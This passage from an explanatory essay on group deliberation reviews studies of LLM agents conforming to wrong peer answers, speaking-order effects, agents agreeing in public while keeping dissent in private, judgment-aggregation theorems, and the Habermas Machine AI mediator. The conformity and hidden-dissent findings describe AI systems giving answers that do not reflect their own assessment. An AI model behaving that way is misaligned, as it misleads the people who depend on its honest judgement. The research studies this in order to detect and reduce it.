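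Tests of conformity usually copy the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had actors all give the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), a model completed a factual statement correctly, then saw three scripted peers complete it with the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to their answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports an average rate of 13.3% across twelve models and 6.7% when the models reasoned step by step, compared with 32% for people.

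Models conform less than people in these tests but agree more in Shao's groups, perhaps because a discussion gives each agent several chances to switch and agents built on one model tend to make the same mistakes. Social pressure may also be the wrong description of what these tests measure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that most of the effect occurs even without a speaker to conform to.

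To test for prior anchoring, Wan and colleagues compared each group's final majority with the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and network, where guessing would give about 50%. But the model had read the full background before giving its direct answer, so some of these matches may reflect the facts of the case. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. Two agents started with assigned opinions on a five-point scale and discussed one of twelve statements. In the journal version, for most of the models, both agents moved towards the same point on the scale for a given topic, usually after a single exchange. Agents that started further from that point moved further. Grok was an exception, and its agents hardly got closer at all.

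In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) argue that groups of agents move toward agreement because agents accept some opinions much more readily than others, not because they simply give in. An earlier version of the work, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiment. The 140 agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. At each step, one agent tried to persuade another, which could then move its opinion one place up or down a seven-point scale.

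Nearly all the agents came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether it was that the ship remained the same or that it had become different. A bias toward one answer can't explain this, because it would have led them to the same conclusion both times. Agents built on Mistral-7B accepted arguments for the statement and mostly rejected arguments against it, so they weren't simply agreeing with whoever spoke last. Agents built on Llama-3-8B did accept almost any opinion, and the earlier version called the agents sycophantic.

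So the dispute is partly about which word describes each model's behavior. Cau and Pansanella use the word "persuasion", but they found that logical fallacies helped change the agents' opinions, so the best argument doesn't necessarily win. Both models are small and old, but a council can easily check for the same bias. It can run the delegates' discussion once on the proposal to close the street and once on the proposal to keep it open. If the delegates endorse both, the council should ignore the result.

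A model can also persuade others much more than they persuade it, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated how to diagnose crops shown in pictures. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Yet its reasoning accounted for 324 of Qwen-VL's changes of verdict, while Qwen-VL's reasoning accounted for 10 of Grok's. Ewa gained influence in the same way in the averaging example, by hardly changing position.

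These causes can operate together, and the mix seems to differ between models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not compared several models in the same set-up while also testing competing mathematical accounts of how their opinions change. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the model or the experiment causes a drift.

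### Who speaks first

Speaking order can have as much effect as the choice of model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, gave 1,000 moral disputes from Reddit to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to agree on who was to blame. In one format, they answered simultaneously and then revised. In the other, they took turns, so later speakers saw earlier verdicts from the same round. A discussion stopped as soon as the models agreed.

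When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 seemed very resistant to changing its verdict. It did so in 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude changed in 28.2% and Gemini in 41.2%. GPT-4.1 seemed much less resistant when the models took turns. Nearly 90% of discussions ended in agreement in the first round when it answered after Claude, compared with about 40% when it answered first. The two models' first verdicts had matched 66% of the time when neither could see the other's.

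Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these tendencies. Each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would give that verdict by 8.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 90%. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.05, or almost no effect, for Claude. But GPT-4.1 also tended to stick with its own verdicts. Once it had given one, its odds of repeating it in the next round were 8.3 times higher.

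When all three models took turns, almost every discussion reached consensus, but the verdict could depend on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, over 70% of the disputes leaned towards GPT-4.1's usual verdict, that the author was not at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude went second. On a panel of delegates, a resident's influence could therefore depend unfairly on when their delegate speaks.

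Instructions also affected how often the models changed their verdicts. The original instructions prioritised the correct verdict and told the models not to change theirs just to reach agreement. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave more weight to consensus, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Yet consensus between GPT-4.1 and Claude rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. The models revised their verdicts simultaneously, so they sometimes swapped positions and still disagreed.

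When models that had started out disagreeing reached consensus, the values they cited, such as personal autonomy or empathy, also overlapped more than at the start. The researchers ran each discussion only once, and newer models may behave differently. But Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, had already found that the first speaker also influenced groups of five agents built on the much older GPT-3.5.

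### Agreeing in public and in private

Baltaji and colleagues also asked their agents for private opinions before and after each discussion. Some agents sided with the group during the discussion but returned to their original opinion in private, so the public consensus did not accurately reflect their views.

Ni and Zou looked for something similar inside the models. One of their statements concerns the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. An agent first answers Madrid, then its three peers all say Rome. Nobody mentions Spain, but a model has to identify the country to find its capital. At the start of the agent's second answer, Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is getting ready to produce.

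In agents that gave in and said Rome, the original country still ranked among the lens's top 100 words or word fragments more often than an unrelated country did. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 in Llama. So an agent can agree with the majority and still keep the premise that led it to disagree. Ni and Zou do not call this premise a belief, and Spain might rank highly just because the model read the question.

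*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to work out when hidden dissent becomes dangerous. In the model, an agent that sees a majority disagree with it states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability *c*. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. If it states its own answer, the visible disagreement makes agents reconsider, which moves them towards the right answer at a net rate γ.

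Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and only a few are right. In each round, the correct minority shrinks in proportion to *ca*, because some of its members hide their answer and then abandon it. It grows in proportion to (1 − *c*)γ, because the others speak up and win people over. It can take over the group only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that *c* must be below a critical rate:

*c** = γ / (γ + *a*)

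With γ at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the critical rate is about 0.55. The minority grows if agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, because the gain is 0.36 and the loss 0.20, but it dies out if they withhold it 70% of the time, when the gain is 0.18 and the loss 0.35. If agents adopt what they say more readily, with *a* at 0.9, the critical rate falls to 0.40. The formula requires each agent to see at least three others, because a single correct statement is a majority for an agent that sees only one other.

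Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks, giving some agents enough clues to find the answer alone. They asked for each agent's private answer in a separate query. The further a group's withholding rate was above the critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion, as the formula predicts. But the agents exchanged only short recommendations and clues, so the results may not carry over to discussions with full arguments.

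### Remedies

**Asking for honesty.** Telling the agents to answer honestly made them withhold less, and their groups gained more from discussion. Telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effects. Mansuri and colleagues also tried forcing the agents always to state the majority's answer, which nearly eliminated the gain. Forcing them always to state their own answer helped only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already said the same thing in public and in private, so their agreement with the majority was sincere and they had no hidden dissent to reveal.

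Telling agents to argue more forcefully can make the opinions they end up with harder to explain. When Baltaji and colleagues told agents to debate in support of their opinions, 15.6% of the private opinions afterwards matched neither the agent's original opinion nor anything said in the debate, compared with 8.9% after more cooperative discussions.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. It halved conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, but in Mansuri and colleagues' groups it made agents privately adopt the majority's answer more often, and switching it off improved the results. This is probably because reasoning helps when an agent can work out the answer for itself, which it can't do in a hidden-profile task when it holds only some of the clues. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises a comparison of 23 models that fits this explanation. Most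 remedies that made models better at resisting wrong peers also made them worse at learning from correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions whose answers a model could derive, but not on very hard science questions or questions of factual recall.

An agent could write down its answer before it sees anyone else's and keep that answer in view. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when Ni and Zou hid it. GPT-4.1's behaviour in the moral disputes suggests the same effect. But this will make an agent hold on to wrong answers as well as right ones, so the council would still have to check whether good arguments can change its mind.

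**Anonymous messages.** The program can remove the labels that show who wrote each message, including those on an agent's own messages. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that this generally reduced switches from right to wrong answers more than switches from wrong to right. It also reports that the bias from knowing identities grows with more rounds and more peers, so anonymity should matter most in long discussions. Anonymity can't remove conformity that doesn't depend on who is speaking.

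**Mixing models.** Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in Wan and colleagues' news stories, compared with 35.7% for groups that combined three versions of GPT. Groups made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen kept more than the mixed groups did. The mixed groups may therefore have done better than the GPT groups because they had fewer agents prone to losing facts, rather than because they were diverse.

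**Keeping a record of the evidence.** Changing the agents' personalities didn't prevent the loss of facts either. Agents told to be stubborn stayed much more divided but lost nearly as many facts as the others. Wan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a shared ledger of evidence. In the simplest version, the program would show every agent the full list of facts in every round and require the final statement to account for each one. The delegates would then still see Dev's walk to the pharmacy after they had all stopped mentioning it. They could ignore it, but someone reading the record would see that they had.

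**Measuring the process.** In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose measures that don't require a correct answer, including influence asymmetry and balance. Influence asymmetry is based on how often agents move towards each agent's previous position. It is 0 if all the agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it. Balance is low when most of the convergence happens in one round. Suppose the standard deviation of opinions falls from 1.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The first step accounts for 1.2 of the total fall of 1.4, so the balance is 1 − 1.2/1.4, or about 0.14. A fall from 1.6 to 0.9 and then to 0.2 would give 0.5.

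These measures matched people's judgements of debates better than consensus did. They can still miss conformity, because one of them, responsiveness, scores an agent higher for moving towards the rest of the group. A language model scores the quality of the agent's reasoning to filter out unsupported moves, but a conforming agent can usually write a plausible justification. Because the scores are based on what agents say in the debate, a council that wants to find hidden dissent also has to ask each delegate in private.

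## Combining verdicts on linked questions

When people still disagree after a good discussion, they usually vote. Majority voting works well for a single yes-or-no question, but it can fail when the answer depends on other questions that also divide the group.

Suppose the residents agree that the street should close if and only if traffic can be rerouted and the shops will keep their trade. They have heard all the arguments and still disagree about whether each condition is met.

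| | Can traffic be rerouted? | Will trade hold? | Close the street? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben and Dev | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe and Ewa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 4–1 |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each resident's answers are consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version a discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. It can also arise when the votes are held at different times. If the panel votes on traffic in March and on trade in May, the two results may commit it to a closure that four members oppose.

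### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The street closes if the panel votes on the two premises and lets the conclusion follow, but stays open if the panel votes only on the conclusion.

The premise-based procedure is faithful to the majority's opinion on each reason. It gives the council a recommendation with an explanation that people can check and challenge. But if the council asked the residents in private, four of the five would not accept the recommendation as their own view.

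List and Pettit describe a worse case, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still wins by two to one, so the group would make the sacrifice under the premise-based procedure.

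The conclusion-based procedure is faithful to the residents' verdicts, but it leaves the panel without a reason for its decision. The panel can't cite traffic, because three residents think it can be rerouted, and it can't cite trade either. The procedure also doesn't show how easily the verdict could change. If new figures convinced everyone that trade would hold, Ben and Dev would join Amara in supporting closure, which would then win by three to two. The minutes should therefore include the votes on the premises, whichever procedure the panel uses.

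### Why other voting rules don't help

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider rules that turn individual answers into group answers and meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual views.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

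The group's answers should also be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted). The theorem is that no rule can meet all these conditions if at least two people are judging two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

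The proof starts from the fact that, under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many people support it, so the rule must treat statements with equal support alike. Suppose that Amara and Ben accept both premises, Chloe accepts only the one about traffic, Dev accepts only the one about trade, and Ewa accepts neither. Three people think traffic can be rerouted, three think trade will hold, and three (Chloe, Dev and Ewa) think the two premises are not both true. The rule must therefore accept all three statements or none.

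If the group accepts both premises and the denial that both are true, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of these three claims, completeness forces it to accept that both premises are true, since it hasn't accepted the denial. But then it must also accept each premise, which it hasn't done. The same argument works for larger odd-numbered groups if we add people in pairs, with one person in each pair accepting both premises and the other accepting neither. In an even-numbered group, half can accept that both premises are true while half deny it, and no rule that treats equal numbers equally can choose between them.

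### What each way out costs

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its requirements.

**Universal domain.** Majority voting gives consistent answers if people's views have the pattern that List (2002) calls unidimensional alignment in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. In this pattern, people can be placed in a row so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of people is odd, the majority's answers are then the same as the middle person's, so they are consistent.

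The panel nearly passes this test. In the order Ben, Dev, Amara, Chloe, Ewa, everyone who is confident about traffic stands to the left of those who aren't, and everyone who is confident about trade stands to the right. But the order fails for closure, because Amara, the only person who supports it, has opponents on both sides. The council can hope that discussion will produce opinions that fit such an order, but it can't require them.

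The panel could relax **anonymity** by letting its chair decide whenever the majority's answers conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors. This arrangement reduces faithfulness of weight, because if Amara is the chair, the street closes with only one supporter.

**Systematicity.** The premise-based procedure gives the premises priority over the conclusion. People must first agree on which propositions are the premises, and they may not. Ewa may be more confident that closing the street is a mistake than she is in any forecast, and infer from this that one of the forecasts must be wrong.

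The procedure also gives members a reason to lie. Ben thinks traffic can be rerouted, but he opposes closure. If he says he doubts the traffic plan, that premise loses three to two, the street stays open, and the minutes record a majority opinion on traffic that the majority doesn't hold. Any of the four opponents could keep the street open alone with a similar lie.

The panel could give up completeness, adopting only propositions with strong support and leaving the rest open. If there are *k* propositions, counting each one and its negation as a single proposition, the group's answers are guaranteed to be consistent when each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. Here *k* is 3, so each answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means at least four out of five. Under this rule, the panel rejects closure and takes no position on either premise.

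That seems the most faithful result in this example, because it attributes to the panel only what four members think and shows that they disagree about why. With a closer vote, however, the panel would have no verdict. A high threshold can also leave obvious gaps. If Amara, Ben and Chloe accepted both premises, Dev only the first and Ewa only the second, each premise would have four votes but closure only three. The panel would have to add closure because it follows from the accepted premises, even though it had missed the threshold.

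**Consistency or deductive closure.** The panel could publish all three majority answers. The council would then read that both conditions for closing the street are met and that the street should stay open, which would not help it decide what to do.

### Whether discussion can solve it

One hope is that people will talk until the problem disappears. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, shows that this is harder than it sounds. The paper represents a discussion as a function from everyone's views beforehand to everyone's views afterwards, and considers five conditions:

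1. The discussion can start from any combination of rational views.
2. Everyone ends with complete and consistent views.
3. If people agree on everything at the start, they still do at the end.
4. Each person's own initial view makes a difference, in at least one case, to where they end up.
5. What a person ends up thinking about a proposition depends only on what the group thought about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

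On linked questions like the panel's, the only discussion that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. The discussion turns five initial views into Ewa's final view, so for her it works like a voting rule. A theorem similar to List and Pettit's shows that any such rule meeting conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 always copies the same person's initial view. If that person were Chloe, Ewa's own initial view would never matter, which breaks condition 4. Ewa must therefore always keep her own initial view, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else.

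List favours dropping the fifth condition. If all five residents deferred to the majority on each question separately, they would all accept both premises but reject closure. If they instead deferred to the majority only on the premises and then worked out the conclusion, they would all support closure. List argues that effective deliberation has to deal with connected propositions together in some way like this. However, people can manipulate this process. Ben's lie about traffic would now change his neighbours' beliefs as well as the result of the vote.

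Allowing people to end up undecided doesn't help much. If the other four conditions hold, each person has a fixed group of peers that includes themselves. After discussion, the person keeps only the opinions that everyone in that group held at the start, so they can lose opinions but never gain any.

The theorem does not account for new evidence, because in this model people's final views depend only on their initial ones. Sales figures from another town could change all five people's minds about trade, even if they had all agreed beforehand.

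### Agreeing on how the options line up

Discussion might make voting work better even if it doesn't bring people to the same verdict. Suppose the panel's members each rank three options. Two residents put full closure first, Sunday closure second and an open street last. Two others put Sunday closure first, an open street second and full closure last. Ewa puts an open street first, full closure second and Sunday closure last because a street that changes from day to day would ruin her delivery schedule.

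Full closure beats Sunday closure by three to two, Sunday closure beats an open street by four to one, and an open street beats full closure by three to two. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to another. If the panel votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can choose the winner.

A cycle can't occur if the rankings are single-peaked. This means that the options have a common order, here from closed to open, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Only Ewa's ranking doesn't fit this pattern. If she came to prefer Sunday closure to full closure, Sunday closure would beat both other options.

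List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect. They used nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, they found the order of options that fitted the most people and recorded the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it. On average, that share rose from about 51% before deliberation to 61% after. The change, in percentage points, depended on how much attention the issue had already received and on how much participants knew at the end:

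| Earlier public attention | Everyone | Less knowledgeable half | More knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +14.1 | +13.3 | +20.9 |
| Moderate | +11.6 | +10.3 | +13.0 |
| High | −0.6 | −10.6 | +8.1 |

The halves are only approximately equal, and the two right-hand columns omit three low-attention issues that had too few knowledge questions. The largest increase was on sharing property-tax revenue among towns around New Haven, from 51.5% to 80.3%. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

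Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so the participants mostly came closer to a meta-consensus, or agreement on what they disagreed about.

The result is less encouraging for the panel, because a plan to close the high street would probably be well known locally. New Haven's airport was a similar issue, and the share rose only from 77.3% to 81.1% there, which could easily be chance. The comparison by knowledge wasn't randomised, so people who finished well informed may have differed in other ways. The polls measured rankings, so they don't show whether discussion lines up people's answers to linked yes-or-no questions.

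Simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) suggest that deliberation tends to create incoherent group preferences when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions.

A shared order can also make the result less faithful to individual views. Ewa's objection to a street that changes from day to day doesn't fit on a scale from closed to open. If she drops it because everyone else talks in terms of that scale, the vote will produce a clear winner, but the group will have stopped considering a real problem with Sunday closure.

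### Moving step by step towards the others

Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018), in *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, propose a procedure for combining the verdicts of AI agents by letting them adjust their answers until they match. They also intend it as a simplified picture of how people reach consensus. Each agent starts with a consistent set of answers. In each round, all the agents see one another's answers, and each moves one step if that reduces its total distance from the others. If several moves are equally good, the agent picks one arbitrarily.

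The result depends on what counts as a step. Applied to the panel's original split, their three definitions give three different outcomes:

| What an agent may do in one step | Outcome for the panel |
|---|---|
| Switch to any consistent set of answers | All five oppose closure |
| Switch to a neighbouring consistent set | All five support closure |
| Change one answer | Nobody moves |

Under the first definition, any two different views are one step apart. Ben and Dev each see two people with the opposite view and only one other with their own, so they switch. Chloe and Ewa do the same, and the two pairs swap views. Meanwhile, Amara arbitrarily joins one side, which gives it three members, and the other two follow. The panel ends up unanimous on both the verdict and the reason, but Amara's choice determines whether that reason is traffic or trade.

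Under the second definition, two sets of answers are neighbours if no other consistent set keeps every answer they share. Ben's view is one step from Amara's and two steps from Chloe's. Moving to Amara's view cuts his total distance to the others from 5 steps to 3. The same is true for the other three opponents, so all four adopt the view that only Amara held.

Under the third definition, the only answer Ben could change without contradicting himself is the one on traffic, and changing it would not bring him closer to the others overall.

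The definitions also differ in what they preserve. If agents can switch to any consistent set, the consensus is always a view that someone held at the start. If they can change only one answer at a time, any consensus they reach keeps every answer they all shared at the start. Neither guarantee holds if agents move between neighbouring sets. For example, if Amara stays at home, the other four oppose closure, but each can get closer to the rest either by accepting both premises or by rejecting both. If they all happen to accept both, they will unanimously decide to close the street, even though they all opposed this at the start.

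When agents can switch to any consistent set of verdicts, an odd-numbered group reaches consensus with probability 1, but two equal camps can keep swapping positions and never agree.

The agents in this procedure exchange no reasons. They change their positions in response to the others' positions, so the rule builds in the conformity that earlier experiments tried to detect. If AI delegates used this procedure, their unanimous verdict would be weak evidence of what their owners would think after hearing the arguments.

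### Combining judgements about arguments

The dilemma also arises when people agree on an argument graph but disagree about which arguments to accept. They can label each argument "in", "out" or "undecided". An argument can be out only if at least one argument attacking it is in.

Suppose the case for closure faces two objections, that traffic would clog the side roads and that trade would fall. Each objection and its counterargument attack each other, so a reasonable person could accept either. With the panel's original views, a majority labels each objection out by three to two and closure out by four to one. The joint labelling then rejects closure without accepting any objection to it.

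*On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* (Caminada and Pigozzi, 2009) offers three methods for reaching a group judgement that never conflicts with any member's own. The sceptical method keeps an argument's label if everyone agrees on it and marks the other arguments undecided. The credulous method also keeps a label if at least one person gives it and nobody gives the opposite one, so an undecided member can't block it. Both methods then withdraw any label that has lost the support it needs from the rest of the graph. The super credulous method starts from the credulous result and adds the labels that follow from it.

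All three leave the panel undecided about everything. They would do so even without Amara, although the four remaining residents all label closure "out". Two of them rely on the traffic objection and two on the trade objection, so the joint labelling leaves both objections undecided and the shared verdict has no support. The result contradicts none of the four, but it fails the test of content because it omits a verdict they all hold.

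*Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-Enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2017) reports randomised experiments on which principles people consider better for combining opinions about arguments. The researchers found that several factors missing from the usual formal models are important to how well a method works. A council therefore can't choose a method from the theorems alone. Before the vote, it should ask the residents which method they would accept, because once they know the split, Amara has a reason to favour voting on the premises and the other four have a reason to favour voting on the conclusion.

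## Drafting a statement of common ground with an AI mediator

The council will want a written recommendation however the panel combines its verdicts, and whoever writes it decides which reasons to include and how strongly to state them. If Chloe writes it, Ewa may suspect that the wording favours the cafés. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at Google DeepMind, gave the job to an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and trained it to write statements that the members of a small group would endorse.

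### How the Habermas Machine works

The procedure is a form of caucus mediation, in which a mediator consults each party privately and then makes a proposal. It takes about fifteen minutes per question.

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion, with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
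4. A program treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner. The machine runs this simulated election several times, with new candidates, to produce several statements.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's first draft.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the draft.
7. The machine writes revised statements using the opinions, the first draft and the critiques, and the members rank these too.
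8. Each member chooses between the first draft and the winning revision.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The researchers trained the larger one on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the smaller one on earlier participants' rankings. The smaller model gives each statement a score for each person. If statement A scores *d* points more than statement B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), or about 73% for a one-point lead.

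Suppose the panel's candidates come down to three, and the model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and Chloe | Close | Close, with permits | Keep open |
| Ben | Close, with permits | Close | Keep open |
| Dev | Close, with permits | Keep open | Close |
| Ewa | Keep open | Close, with permits | Close |

Closure with permits wins because it beats full closure by three to two and an open street by four to one. But if the model misreads Ewa's remarks about her customers and gives her the same ranking as Amara, full closure beats closure with permits by three to two and wins instead. The residents can vote down a bad draft later, but they can choose only from the drafts the machine shows them.

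In their 2026 reassessment, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the machine's success at winning endorsement to the simulated election. They warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and they suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. A panel of five residents could read and rank all sixteen statements without any predictions, since at about 125 words each the statements total 2,000 words.

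In 2022, Bakker and colleagues described an earlier system that combined predicted scores instead of rankings. It could favour the statement with the highest average score or the one whose lowest individual score was highest. Scores are simpler to combine, but combining them assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate.

### Whether people liked the drafts

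In the research, 5,734 UK adults discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues put 439 people into 75 groups and chose one member of each group at random to act as a human mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The other members compared each mediator's statement with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

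That is a modest lead over lay people writing a first draft. The experiment didn't test professional mediators. Neither the lay mediators nor the machine received critiques, so it also doesn't show how the machine would compare with someone who could ask the group what was wrong and revise.

The machine's statements were also longer than the human mediators', at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate group of 155 raters, who hadn't been in the discussion groups, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

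The critiques helped. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To test whether people might like a revision simply because they had put work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. Participants ranked the revisions that used them higher, again after allowing for length.

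### Whether groups came closer together

Before and after each session, participants said how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average across the three cohorts. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so an 8-point rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

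In the first cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Being on the same side is a weaker test than accepting a joint position, because someone who somewhat agrees counts the same as someone who strongly agrees.

In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement didn't change. Reading others' opinions therefore doesn't explain the convergence. These people couldn't answer an argument or ask a question, although the article's summary describes them as exchanging views directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the effect doesn't seem to require an AI and may come from the caucus procedure itself.

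People didn't always notice that their views had changed. They reported no change after 60.3% of rounds and a move closer to the group's view after 30.1%. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the group's final statement two-thirds of the time and their own original opinion one-third of the time. A council applying the test of endorsement would want to know who chose their own opinion, and whether they were mostly in the minority.

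The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement rose as before, and separate groups tended to move in the same direction on some questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

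Similar arguments could have persuaded people in different groups, or the machine could have moved them all in the same direction. The researchers tested whether people moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned towards it. They found no statistically significant link, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible.

### How much weight the minority gets

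To measure each side's influence on the text, the researchers used an encoder, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers (768 in this case) so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For every question they encoded one sentence in favour and one against. The line between the two gives a scale on which any text has a position. If *y* is the list for the sentence in favour, *n* the list for the sentence against and *t* the list for the text, one way to write the position is

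(*t* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|²

which equals 1 for the sentence in favour and 0 for the one against. The researchers then treated each group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions. The minority weight is the total weight on the members who began in the minority.

Suppose Amara's opinion scores 0.9, Ben's 0.8, Chloe's 0.7, Dev's 0.3 and Ewa's 0.1. The three supporters of closure average 0.8 and the two opponents average 0.2. If members on the same side count equally, a draft that scores 0.56 gives the opponents a weight of 0.4, equal to their share of the panel.

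Across the experiments, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revisions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. The revisions give minorities slightly more than proportional weight, but people who object to more of a draft arguably deserve more say in correcting it.

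The panel can't use these figures to judge whether its own draft is fair. The draft at 0.56 also fits a weight of 0.34 for Ewa and none for Dev, or 0.48 for Dev and none for Ewa. Researchers can estimate the weights only by pooling many groups. The result is an average, so a minority weight of 0.29 could come from weights of 0.58 in half the groups and zero in the other half.

The scale also measures only which side a text takes, not the reasons it gives. "We are divided but lean towards closure" might score 0.56 without mentioning the pharmacy. It is a rough measure even of sides, since the scores of people's opinions accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues also called the measure imperfect because good common ground often reframes the question. For example, closure with permits is a new plan that averaging "yes" and "no"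 would not produce.

Participants moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the revised statements leaned towards the minority. About 77% of discussions in the three main cohorts began with a disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. These figures probably understate the pull towards the majority, because the minority would grow more often if people switched sides at random. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it.

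A statement can cover Dev's objection at length and still show him that most of the group disagrees with him. The researchers found no sign that groups moved more when a larger share of the statements leaned towards the majority, and they concluded that the statements' content had persuaded people. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure. Privacy makes it unlikely that participants were only pretending to agree, but it doesn't rule out the sincere drift towards the majority that worried Elster.

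### Agreement as the goal

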